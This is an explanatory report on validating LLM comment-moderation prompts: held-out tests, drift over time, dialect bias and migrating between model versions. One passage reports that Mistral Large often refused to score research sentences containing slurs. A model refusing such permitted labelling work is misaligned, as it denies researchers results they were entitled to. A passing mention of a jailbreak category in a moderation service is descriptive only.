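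On those new texts, the median accuracy was 0.85 and the median F1 was 0.71. On nine of the 27 tasks, precision or recall was below 0.5, meaning that more than half of GPT-4's positive labels were wrong or that it missed more than half of the cases it should have found. Even within one collection of political speeches, F1 was 0.81 for one task and 0.26 for another. GPT-4 did worse on tasks that required cultural knowledge, such as telling national, racial and religious identities apart, or inferences about the surrounding conversation, both of which comment moderation often requires.

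The experiment is weaker evidence on whether revision helped, because the researchers compared the prompts before and after revision only on the 250 texts that had supplied the errors. Accuracy and F1 mostly rose a little, because precision improved. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that recall fell on more tasks than it rose. It also warns that rescoring the same texts is overfitting, so the gain on new texts was probably smaller.

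The study also suggests that a site with plenty of labels could train a smaller model instead of prompting a large one. The researchers trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model than GPT-4, on the human labels. GPT-4 did better on 18 of 27 tasks when BERT had 250 training texts, but with 1,000, BERT did better on 10 of the 14 tasks that had enough data. GPT-4 is now old, so a current model might do better against BERT, but a site that has labelled 1,000 comments could try both approaches.

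Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, made the missing comparison, testing both the original and the revised instructions on new texts. Their task was biomedical. Models had to mark the names of diseases, chemicals and other entities in research abstracts, with the exact start and end of each name. A model compared its own labels with the human ones on ten documents, picked the most common type of error, and added a rule to the guidelines. It repeated this until the score on the ten documents stopped rising. The researchers then measured F1 on 100 other documents. These are the results for two of the three data sets:

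| Data set and model | No guidelines | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases, GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Diseases, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Diseases, DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Chemicals and diseases, GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Chemicals and diseases, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Chemicals and diseases, DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

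Including the guidelines helped far more than revising them. The revisions added 0.01 to 0.03, and Gemini was the only model for which these gains were statistically significant on every data set. The new rules also caused new false positives. One rule required the model to mark each condition in a list of a patient's features. On the ten documents, it cut missed names in the targeted category from seven to one, but it also led the model to mark a phrase that the human annotators had left unmarked in a description of a disorder. The researchers say that ten documents may be too few, because common types of error may not appear in them.

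The size of these gains won't carry over to moderation, where the model gives each comment one label and doesn't have to find exact boundaries. But the news site could see a similar pattern, with most of the benefit coming from giving the model the policy and little from later edits.

### Optimised prompts on held-out hate speech

The test closest to moderation used Ethos, the collection of online comments on which ProTeGi's developers had tried their optimiser. In *From Errors to Rules*, Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave several optimisers 200 comments for tuning and 100 for choosing a prompt, then tested the chosen prompts on 698 other comments. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and averaged the figures over five runs.

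| Method | Accuracy on unseen comments |
|---|---|
| 20 random labelled examples | 85.6% |
| 20 examples chosen for variety | 85.4% |
| APE, which picks the best of five generated instructions | 63.4% |
| GEPA, which evolves instructions using feedback on errors | 87.0% |
| ERGO, the researchers' own method, which writes rules from errors | 88.1% |
| DSPy, which searches combinations of instructions and examples | 88.4% |

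ERGO's accuracy rose from 68 percent to more than 88 percent within three rounds, but the starting prompt only told the model to choose between the labels "True" and "False", and seems never to have mentioned hate speech. A prompt with twenty random examples is a fairer baseline, and the two best optimisers beat it by less than three points.

The most important rule ERGO wrote from the errors required a comment both to target people for their identity and to dehumanise or threaten them to count as hate speech. Later rules excluded insults based on occupation or economic status. Cui and colleagues note that these rules fit the criterion behind the Ethos labels and that other data sets may need different ones. At the news site, the same rules would let through the bus-lane comment, which insults people for their opinions rather than their identity. Passing a test on unseen Ethos comments therefore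 supports using the prompt to apply Ethos's definition of hate speech, but not a broader one.

Across all eight data sets in the experiment, most of them unrelated to moderation, optimisation had no average advantage. Random examples and ERGO both averaged 85.6 percent, and DSPy averaged 85.7. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for systems that combine several prompts. Of 72 optimisation runs with Claude Haiku, 49 percent ended below the zero-shot score, but on one of the four tasks all six optimisers beat that score.

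Cui and colleagues suggest a way to tell such tasks apart. Error-driven rules helped most when many errors came from the same confusion. For example, in a data set of questions sorted by type, the human labels put companies under "human beings", which the category's name doesn't suggest. One misjudged question led to a rule that corrected more than 25 test questions. If 12 of the news site's 30 errors are insults to groups, a rule about groups has a good chance of helping with new comments. Separate rules for 30 unrelated errors probably won't help.

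### Freezing the prompt before the test

Standard advice on prompting doesn't reliably carry over to new tasks either. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested this advice with six open models on four tasks: judging how far speakers in European Union meetings approved of a proposal, how distant climate change seems in parliamentary speeches, whether economic news is positive, and what New Zealand politicians were speaking about. They fixed the definitions and examples in advance, then added or removed one technique at a time.

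Adding labelled examples raised DeepSeek R1's average F1 by about 0.05 but lowered the averages of the two best zero-shot models, GPT OSS and Qwen 3, by about 0.04 and 0.03. Some effects on single tasks were much larger:

| Model and task | Technique | F1 without it | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, climate speeches | Labelled examples | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1, climate speeches | Expert role | 0.57 | 0.23 |
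| Llama 3.1, climate speeches | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1, economic news | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.71 | 0.47 |

These are extreme cases, and three of them come from the climate task, where a few changed labels could move the score considerably. That score combines three questions, each asked only about the sentences that qualified under the previous one, and only about 45 of the 1,037 sentences reached the last question. Llama 3.1's sharp drop with an expert role also contrasts with Çelebi and Penczynski's finding that a role alone had no significant effect. Even so, a site can't assume that a technique will improve its own model's judgements, or that it won't make them worse.

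Like Fang and colleagues, McLaren and colleagues recommend freezing a revised prompt and testing it on unused labels. They say researchers can avoid this extra test set by giving the model the human guidelines exactly as the annotators received them. People and models then work from identical instructions, and nobody has fitted the wording to a particular set of texts. This works better with a detailed codebook than with a vague rule such as "Keep it civil".

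The news site should freeze the whole configuration, including the cut-off and the program that reads the replies, and use it unchanged for all three levels of testing. If the site adjusts the prompt between the spring and autumn tests, a lower score in autumn could come from the new comments or from the adjustment.

### Later comments from the same site

For a site that plans to keep using its prompt, the most important test is on later comments. This test is also the most neglected, and hardly any published experiments seem to tune a moderation prompt and then test it on later comments from the same site. Experiments usually split an old collection at random, so the tuning and test comments cover the same events.

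The closest substitute is a test of fixed prompts on posts from different years. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 without tuning any prompts. GPT-4o had the best overall score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers argue that models depend too much on older meanings of words. "Gammon", for example, used to mean only ham but became a political insult in Britain.

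Much of GPT-4o's decline has a simpler explanation. Some models in the experiment flagged almost nothing, and their scores make it possible to estimate how many posts were hateful each year. GPT-4o's own scores then give its approximate error rates:

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that were hateful | about 50% | about 30% |
| Hateful posts that GPT-4o found | about 80% | about 80% |
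| Other posts that it wrongly flagged | about 30% | about 36% |
| F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |

If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 error rates, F1 would still have dropped to about 0.64 because hateful posts became rarer in the sample. The rise in wrongful flags could be due to chance, since the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts. The results therefore give little evidence that GPT-4o became worse at recognising hate speech. The change would still matter to moderators, because the share of correct flags fell from about 73 to 48 percent.

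A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues isolates the effect of new vocabulary. It uses 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, where one sentence replaces a word in the other with a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling". GPT-4o changed its label in 9.4 percent of the pairs. A news site's readers also invent words. After the bus lane opens, some might start calling cyclists "lane lice", a term that appears in no comment in the tuning set.

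Software that tracks changes in vocabulary can't replace new labels. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for monitoring toxicity models, adds separate monitors for harmful content and for likely misses, because a model can miss more harmful content even when the text as a whole changes only slightly. The news site should have moderators label a random sample that includes comments the model passed, because any insults it missed will be among them.

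The site can carry out its own later test by freezing the prompt in spring and labelling a fresh random sample in autumn. It should run the first prompt on both samples too. Suppose the share of insults is the same in both seasons and the site gets one of these two results:

| Prompt | Kappa in spring | Autumn, gain persists | Autumn, gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
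| Revised | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The revised prompt's kappa falls in both cases, so the site needs the first prompt's scores to tell them apart. If the first prompt's kappa falls just as much, the autumn comments are probably harder, and the revision is still worth keeping. If the revised prompt loses almost all of its advantage over the first prompt, its new rules mostly suited the spring's topics. The site should also measure agreement between moderators again, because people may find the new comments harder too.

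### Other communities, topics and languages

When researchers test a tuned prompt on a different source of text, they are looking at distribution shift, a difference between the texts used for tuning and those the prompt later meets. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, measured its effect with GPT-3.5 and 16 data sets, none of them about moderation. They tuned a prompt on each data set and tested it on others for the same task. Here are some of their accuracy figures for judging whether reviews are positive:

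| Prompt tuned on | Tested on Yelp | Tested on Flipkart |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp (local businesses) | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Flipkart (an online shop) | 69.1% | 85.1% |
| IMDB (films) | 71.1% | 76.9% |
| Amazon (an online shop) | 75.5% | 85.6% |

On Yelp, the prompt tuned on Flipkart scored more than ten points lower than the one tuned on Yelp, but on Flipkart, the prompt tuned on Amazon did as well as Flipkart's own. Results also varied more with prompts tuned on another site. Over five runs, accuracy on Yelp had a standard deviation of 8.7 points with prompts tuned on Flipkart, compared with 0.7 for those tuned on Yelp. The comparison shows what a site might lose by not tuning again, but it doesn't show whether a prompt tuned elsewhere is worse than an untuned one, because no untuned prompt was included.

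Prompts generally carried over better when the two data sets had similar texts and a similar mix of labels, though this didn't explain every result. A more varied tuning set may also help. On questions about social situations, a prompt tuned on a more varied set of questions scored 79.9 percent, while the prompt tuned on the social questions themselves scored 75.6 percent. The news site therefore has a reason to include several topics in its tuning set, even if most insults appear under articles about politics.

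The researchers also tried to adapt prompts to new texts without new human labels. They had the model label the texts with several prompts, kept the labels that enough prompts produced, and tuned on those and the old data. They report large improvements on the new texts. The method is risky in moderation, because prompts that define an insult wrongly in the same way will produce the same wrong label.

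There is less direct evidence from hate speech. In Casanova and colleagues' experiment with borrowed definitions, a definition from the wrong data set could greatly lower accuracy. A stricter design leaves out one data set completely and tests on it afterwards. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) did this for nine hate speech data sets, but it trained a model instead of tuning a prompt. Its few-shot prompts did no better than its zero-shot prompts, and it cites earlier work in which the benefit of examples varied between languages. A site that publishes in two languages should therefore test its prompt in each.

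A low score in another community may mean that the comments are harder for the model or that the community has different rules. Suppose the news site tries its prompt on 100 comments from the football forum, where friendly abuse is normal. Moderators from the news site and the forum each label the comments by their own site's policy. If the model agrees with the news moderators on 84 comments and with the forum moderators on 70, it handles football comments about as well as news comments. To work for the forum, the prompt needs the forum's policy, and rewording the news site's policy won't help.

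### How an average can hide harm

A revised prompt can pass any of these tests on average and still make things worse for some comments. The clearest worked case again comes from disease names. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, had GPT-4o label research abstracts with the original human guidelines, with guidelines revised by a model, and with guidelines revised by a human expert who used the model's error report. The table gives F1 for each category:

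| Category | Original | Revised by a model | Revised by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disease names | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Specific diseases | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Classes of disease | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Names that modify another noun | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Phrases that combine several diseases | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The expert's version had the best overall score but the worst score for combined phrases. The recall figures suggest that there were only about 20 of these phrases, too few to affect the average much. Similarly, a moderation prompt could have the best overall score but do worst for a small group of readers.

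Dialect is a well-studied example. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech data sets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put tweets in African-American English into negative classes, such as hateful or abusive, more often than tweets in Standard American English. They also wrongly flagged more of the African-American English tweets. When Okpala and Cheng added information about dialect to the prompts, a larger share of African-American English tweets ended up in negative classes.

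*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) found the opposite effect in people. Annotators who learned that a tweet was in African-American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A person may take the dialect as a reason to reconsider what a word means in context. It isn't clear why the models' labels moved the other way, but the result shows that an edit meant to protect a group can harm it. A site that adds "Some readers write in dialect" to its prompt has to check how the change affects the labels on those readers' comments.

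The bias appears even when dialect isn't mentioned. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models on 20 messages, each written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Eighteen of the models rated the vernacular versions as toxic more often, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. The gap may be different for real comments under a detailed policy, because the prompts contained no moderation policy and Törnberg created the vernacular versions by applying a list of grammatical features.

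Törnberg argues that comparing the model's output with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal such a bias, and simple arithmetic supports this. If 5 percent of the news site's readers write in dialect, about 15 of its 300 test comments come from them. A gap of 9 percentage points would then cause only one or two extra wrongful flags.

### Reporting results by group and topic

The news site can look for such problems by dividing its test results before it averages them. For each group, it should list the number of comments and both kinds of error, for the first prompt as well as the revised one. Kappa and F1 are less suitable because they depend on how common insults are in each group. The results might look like this:

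| Comments | Acceptable comments wrongly flagged, first prompt | Revised prompt | Insults missed, first prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 of 240 | 22 of 240 | 15 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Local politics | 16 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Crime | 6 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Sport | 8 of 80 | 9 of 80 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| In the local dialect (also counted above) | 3 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

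Overall, accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.89 and kappa from 0.57 to 0.68. Almost all of the improvement comes from politics and crime, and sport gets slightly worse. The model wrongly flags 29 percent of acceptable comments in dialect, up from 12.5 percent.

That increase is concerning, but 24 such comments are too few to establish it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the revised prompt's rate runs from about 15 to 49 percent. Even if the revised prompt mislabelled four comments that the original had labelled correctly and corrected none, McNemar's test would give p = 0.125. The site should label perhaps 200 more acceptable comments in dialect, which would narrow the margin of error to about 6 percentage points either way. Until then, it could send flagged comments in dialect to a moderator instead of removing them automatically.

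The site should choose its groups before it sees the results, and keep the list short to limit false alarms. It should also ask people who know the dialect to identify the comments written in it, because software that guesses a writer's background makes errors.

Human labels can hide the harm if they contain the same bias. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* found that features of African-American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used data sets. If the news site's moderators also misread the dialect, a model that copies their mistakes will look accurate. Moderators who know the dialect should label the comments written in it.

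Matched pairs like Törnberg's avoid this problem because they don't need human labels. The site could ask dialect speakers to rewrite 100 acceptable comments without changing their meaning, then run both versions through the model. Suppose the model flags only the dialect version in 12 pairs and only the standard version in 3. If dialect made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5 percent of the time. The site can run the same pairs with the first prompt to find out whether the gap existed before the revision.

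## Changing the model version

The news site's test results apply to one model. The site will eventually have to switch to another, and a prompt refined on the first may not suit it. In each round of refinement, the site read the first model's errors and wrote rules to correct them. If that model classified harsh criticism as insults, the prompt now contains a sentence telling it not to. The same sentence might cause a model that never made this mistake to let insults through.

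Models also differ before anyone gives them a policy. Casanova and colleagues found that models describe "toxic" in different ways. Some models flag borderline comments more readily, and some write a paragraph when the site's program needs a single word.

### Pinned versions, moving names and retirements

A site that uses a provider's model names it in every request. A pinned name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, refers to one dated version. Other names can switch to a newer version without any change to the site's code. In April 2026, DeepSeek announced that the name deepseek-chat now pointed to its new V4-Flash model and would stop working in July. A later release, V4-Flash-0731, had the same structure and size as the preview version but new post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Such a change is hard to notice from outside, but it could affect how the model applies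 a policy.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. If a site uses a model name that the provider can switch to a new version, it can watch for such changes by sending the model the same 200 comments every week. At the rate Yue and Vance measured for repeated runs, about five labels would change by chance, so twelve changes would be a strong warning. Pinning the version makes unexpected changes in behaviour less likely but doesn't rule them out, because many providers don't fully document changes to the systems that run their models, as Fang and colleagues point out.

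Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, and recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement. OpenAI's policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but the company lists the GPT-4o notice as given on October 14, 2026, only three months before the shutdown. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice, and requests to a retired model fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Cui and colleagues used for their hate speech prompts in 2026, had a retirement date of November 30 that year.

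A forced move to a new model version can also change other parts of the configuration. Anthropic's API version dated October 21, 2026 rejects requests that set a temperature, so a site that had fixed it at zero can't keep that setting. With a ready-made moderation service, even the policy may change. Mistral replaced its 2411 moderation model with version 2603, which splits "Dangerous and Criminal Content" into two categories and adds one for jailbreaking (attempts to get around an AI system's rules). A site can't use human labels for the old combined category to check whether the new model chooses correctly between the two new ones.

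### Seven systems and the same sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on over 1.3 million artificial sentences to see how much the choice of model could matter. They built each hateful sentence from the word "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to act against the group. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so differences between groups could not come from the rest of the wording. They also built positive and neutral sentences to check for false alarms.

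Each system gave scores from 0 to 1. Most of the systems have since been replaced or are about to close:

| System | Average score for hateful sentences | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | Replaced by version 2603 |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | 0.80 | Superseded by Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3 | between 0.58 and 0.71 | Superseded by V4 |
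| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | between 0.58 and 0.71 | Retired in October 2025 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | between 0.58 and 0.71 | No retirement announced, but the tested name ends in "latest" and may now lead to another version |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | Closes on January 14, 2027 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | Closes on December 31, 2026 |

The systems' scores varied most for groups defined by education, special interests (such as animal rights activists) and class, with standard deviations of 0.30 to 0.31. They varied least for sexual orientation (0.19), gender (0.22) and race (0.23). For sentences about "woke people", average scores ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 with Mistral's. For sentences about Christians, they ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. This matters to the news site because its readers mostly insult each other as cyclists, drivers or supporters of the mayor, groups closer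 to those on which the systems disagreed most.

The averages exaggerate the disagreement about labels because the systems use different scales. Mistral's moderation service flagged sentences that scored above about 0.63, while OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40. A different cut-off could therefore close some of the gap, but no single cut-off can make OpenAI's service treat Christians and "woke people" as similarly as Mistral's does. OpenAI's service gave sentences about Christians an average score of 0.81 and the same sentences about "woke people" 0.42, while Mistral's averages were 0.97 and 0.94.

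The systems also differed in which sentences they scored as hateful. For positive sentences containing a slur against Black people, such as "All [slur] are great people", Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores of 0.86 to nearly 1, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.02 to 0.14. A site that switched between systems like these could start removing comments that quote a slur to object to it.

Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to measure how the models classify it without one. A detailed policy would probably bring the models' labels closer together. Mistral Large's results should also be read with caution because it often refused to score sentences containing slurs.

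### Measured changes between versions

Successive versions of one system can disagree, just as different companies' systems can. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting users keep using an older version. Hartmann and colleagues report that other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of texts for testing language models. About 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a published toxicity comparison. Because nearly all the changes went in one direction, a lower cut-off might have restored many of the old labels.

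The best-known early measurements for chatbots come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. This does not show a collapse in mathematical ability, because the June version answered "not prime" 98.7 percent of the time, which would be right for about half the numbers whatever its ability. Similarly, if a moderation model started passing almost every comment, its accuracy would depend mostly on how many of the comments were acceptable.

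The prompt told the models to think step by step. In March this raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24 points compared with a prompt that asked only for the answer. In June it made almost no difference, because GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out the steps, and its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. For GPT-3.5, the same instruction lowered accuracy by about 1 point in March and raised it by almost 16 in June. A site that had tested the instruction only in March would have misjudged its effect on both June versions.

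Chance explains little of this. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Chen and colleagues found that a single version gave different answers to 2.8 and 7.0 percent of repeated questions. Between March and June, 68 percent of GPT-4's answers changed on another mathematical task. These models are no longer current and the tasks weren't moderation, so the sizes of these changes can't be used to predict the effect of an upgrade today.

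### Whether a tuned prompt keeps its advantage

In more recent experiments, prompts tuned on one model and then used on another gave mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, 31 of 49 such transfers raised the second model's score, 16 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged. One prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5 to 17.6 percent.

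*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found less benefit from swapping prompts among 11 models, tested on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. On average, a borrowed prompt changed 9.6 percent of a model's answers and lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points compared with its usual prompt.

Even when a prompt carries over, it often helps the second model less. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks. The tuned prompts usually beat the originals on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases they did worse. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a prompt tuned on a smaller "Flash" model raised the larger "Pro" model's success on a bracket-matching task from 72.5 to 80 percent, but the smaller model reached 91 percent with the same prompt. A site that used the prompt for this task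 and upgraded from Flash to Pro would have got worse results.

Whether a tuned prompt still helps on a new model may depend more on which part of the prompt was tuned than on which model it was tuned for. *APO-DD* (2026) used Qwen3.5-9B to tune prompts for separating overlapping conversations in a group chat. Prompts with rewritten task instructions generally also beat the original prompt on Gemma-4-12B. Changes to how the prompt presented the chat had helped Qwen, but mostly made results worse than the original on Gemma. This suggests that a clear explanation of the task carries over better than a layout that happens to suit one model.

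Shortening a prompt can also make it work on only one model. For each of several models, *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the shortest version that still worked. The version made for Gemma-2-9B also worked on five other models, with an average score of 96.7 percent for meeting the task's requirements. The version made for Qwen-2.5-32B gave no usable output on any of the other five. If the news site has shortened its output instruction to save money, it should restore the full wording before trying a new model.

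*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that read written instructions but return a choice or a probability instead of text. Adding past decisions on similar posts generally helped Jev tell harmful posts from harmless ones, but often only changed how many posts Laya flagged. An addition that improved one model's judgement could therefore just make the next model stricter or more lenient, so the flagging rate needs checking separately.

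The news site will have to move its tuned moderation prompt from one version of a model to the next, and none of these experiments tested that. Their results still give the site good reason to keep the prompt's policy, definitions and exceptions, but less reason to keep edits that only changed the layout.

### Less sensitive to wording, but not equally strict

Some evidence suggests that newer models depend less on careful prompting. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared three pairs of older and newer models on 218 programming tasks. Examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, and sometimes made its results worse. But Qwen2.5 still gained substantially from examples. The Mistral pair gave mixed results, and its newer model was far larger, so the effects of age and size can't be separated.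 On classification, Çelebi and Penczynski's smallest model was easily affected by layout when its instructions were brief. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) leaves to future work the question of when newer or larger models label more consistently.

There is stronger evidence that models differ in how many comments they flag. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, the choice of model was the largest source of variance. In Yue and Vance's test, even two recent models from one company, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, differed by about five percentage points in the share of comments they flagged.

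These findings are compatible, because a model can give a comment the same label under ten wordings of a rule and still flag far fewer comments than its predecessor. An upgrade might therefore save the site some work on wording, but the site still has to check what share of comments the new model flags.

### Moving the news site to a new version

Suppose the provider announces that it will retire the site's model in three months. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before switching. The site should include its frozen test set in these requests, changing only the model's name and keeping the same prompt, output format and cut-off. If the new version rejects an old setting, the site should record that as a second change. It should count unreadable replies before comparing the models' decisions, because a program that blocks a comment whenever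 it can't read the reply would make the new version look stricter than it is.

Take 200 of the test comments, 40 of which the moderators would remove. The old version flags 50 and the new one flags 30, but both have an accuracy of 0.85:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 50 | 30 |
| Insults found | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 20 of 160 | 10 of 160 |
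| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.48 |

The new version misses ten more insults and wrongly flags ten fewer acceptable comments, so the total number of errors stays at 30. To see which decisions changed, the site tabulates them in both directions:

| Change of label | Moderators remove | Moderators keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the old version only | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Flagged by the new version only | 2 | 2 | 4 |
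| No change | 26 | 146 | 172 |

Of the 28 labels that change, 14 correct an error and 14 introduce one, so a test of accuracy shows no difference. But 24 of the 28 change from flagged to passed. If the two versions were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 10,000 tries. The site should also run the old version twice. If only five labels change between those runs, random variation can't account for the 28.

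The site's first response should be to reset the cut-off, not to rewrite the insult rule. If its prompt asks only for VIOLATION or SAFE, it has no cut-off to move, so it first has to ask both versions for a rating. It then lowers the new version's cut-off until both flag the same number of comments. It should do this on the selection set and use the test comments only to check the result. Two outcomes are possible, shown here with 50 flags:

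| Configuration | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| New version, if the cut-off was the problem | 32 | 18 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| New version, if it ranks comments differently | 24 | 26 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

In the first outcome, the new version ranks comments at least as well as the old one, and the policy can stay as it is. In the second, lowering the cut-off mostly adds wrongful flags. The site then has to read the new version's errors on its exploration set, revise the prompt and label a new test set. Before that, it should try its original prompt on the new version. If the original prompt does as well as the refined one, some of the refined prompt's rules may only have corrected mistakes that the new version doesn't make.

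After the cut-off is set, the site runs both versions on live comments for a few weeks, with only the old version's labels taking effect. Moderators review the comments on which the two disagree, without knowing which version flagged them. If the versions disagree on 3 percent of 10,000 comments, moderators have 300 to read, which takes two and a half hours at half a minute each. These comments show which version makes fewer errors, but not how often both are wrong. To estimate that, moderators also need to label a random sample of the comments on which the versions agree.

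After switching to the new version, the site needs to be able to return to the old one if wrongful removals rise. It can do so until the old version's retirement date if it keeps the complete old configuration. It should store the prompt, the cut-off and the test results on its own computers. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its reusable prompt objects and told developers to move the text into their own code.

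After the retirement date, the site can only go back to a model that nobody can withdraw. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, recommend choosing a backup among open-weight models, which users can download and keep. They tested models on nine text-labelling tasks from management research, and whenever a closed model did best, at least one open-weight model showed no statistically detectable difference in performance.

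They consider 100 to 200 documents typically enough for such an assessment, but a sample that small can miss a real difference in accuracy. If two models labelled 15 percent of 200 comments differently, a comparison would often fail to detect an accuracy difference of less than about eight percentage points. The news site should therefore test its backup on more than 200 comments while the old version is still available for comparison.

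## Measuring, reducing and reporting the remaining variation

The news site could have written its insult rule in several equally good ways, and each would have given slightly different labels. Some labels would also change if the site ran the same prompt again. The site can measure this variation without human labels, but it needs human labels to find out how many of the model's labels are right.

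### Scoring stability across runs and wordings

The site first runs its final prompt several times without changes. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes such a baseline, with five identical runs on 100 samples for each model. The site then writes a few paraphrases of the prompt, keeping the output instruction the same, and runs them on the same comments. If the labels differ more between paraphrases than between identical runs, the extra variation comes from the wording.

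There are two similar ways to turn the results into a score. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, proposes "inter-prompt reliability", which starts from the share of comments that two prompts label identically:

pairwise agreement = comments with the same label / all comments

The average over all pairs of prompts shows how stable the labels are, and the standard deviation shows whether some pairs agree much less than others. The Prompt Stability Score, from *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, is Krippendorff's alpha with runs or paraphrases in place of human labellers:

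alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The "intra-prompt" score compares repeated runs of one prompt, and the "inter-prompt" score compares paraphrases. Suppose the news site tries three wordings of its prompt on ten comments:

| Comment | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | VIOLATION | VIOLATION | VIOLATION | remove |
| 3 | VIOLATION | VIOLATION | SAFE | remove |
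| 4 | VIOLATION | SAFE | SAFE | keep |
| 5 | SAFE | SAFE | SAFE | remove |
| 6 to 10 | SAFE | SAFE | SAFE | keep |

A and B agree on nine comments, B and C on nine, and A and C on eight. Average pairwise agreement is therefore 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The observed disagreement is the remaining 0.13. Of the 30 labels in total, 9 are VIOLATION and 21 are SAFE, so two labels drawn at random would differ with a probability of 2 × 9 × 21 / (30 × 29) = 0.43. This gives

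alpha = 1 − 0.133 / 0.434 = 0.69

Like kappa, alpha is lower than plain agreement because it corrects for agreement by chance. The stability score's developers suggest investigating any score below 0.8, but they don't treat 0.8 as a pass mark. Ten comments are far too few for a reliable score, so the site should use at least its 200 comments.

Comment 5 shows why a high score isn't enough. All three wordings let the insult through, so it counts as perfectly stable.

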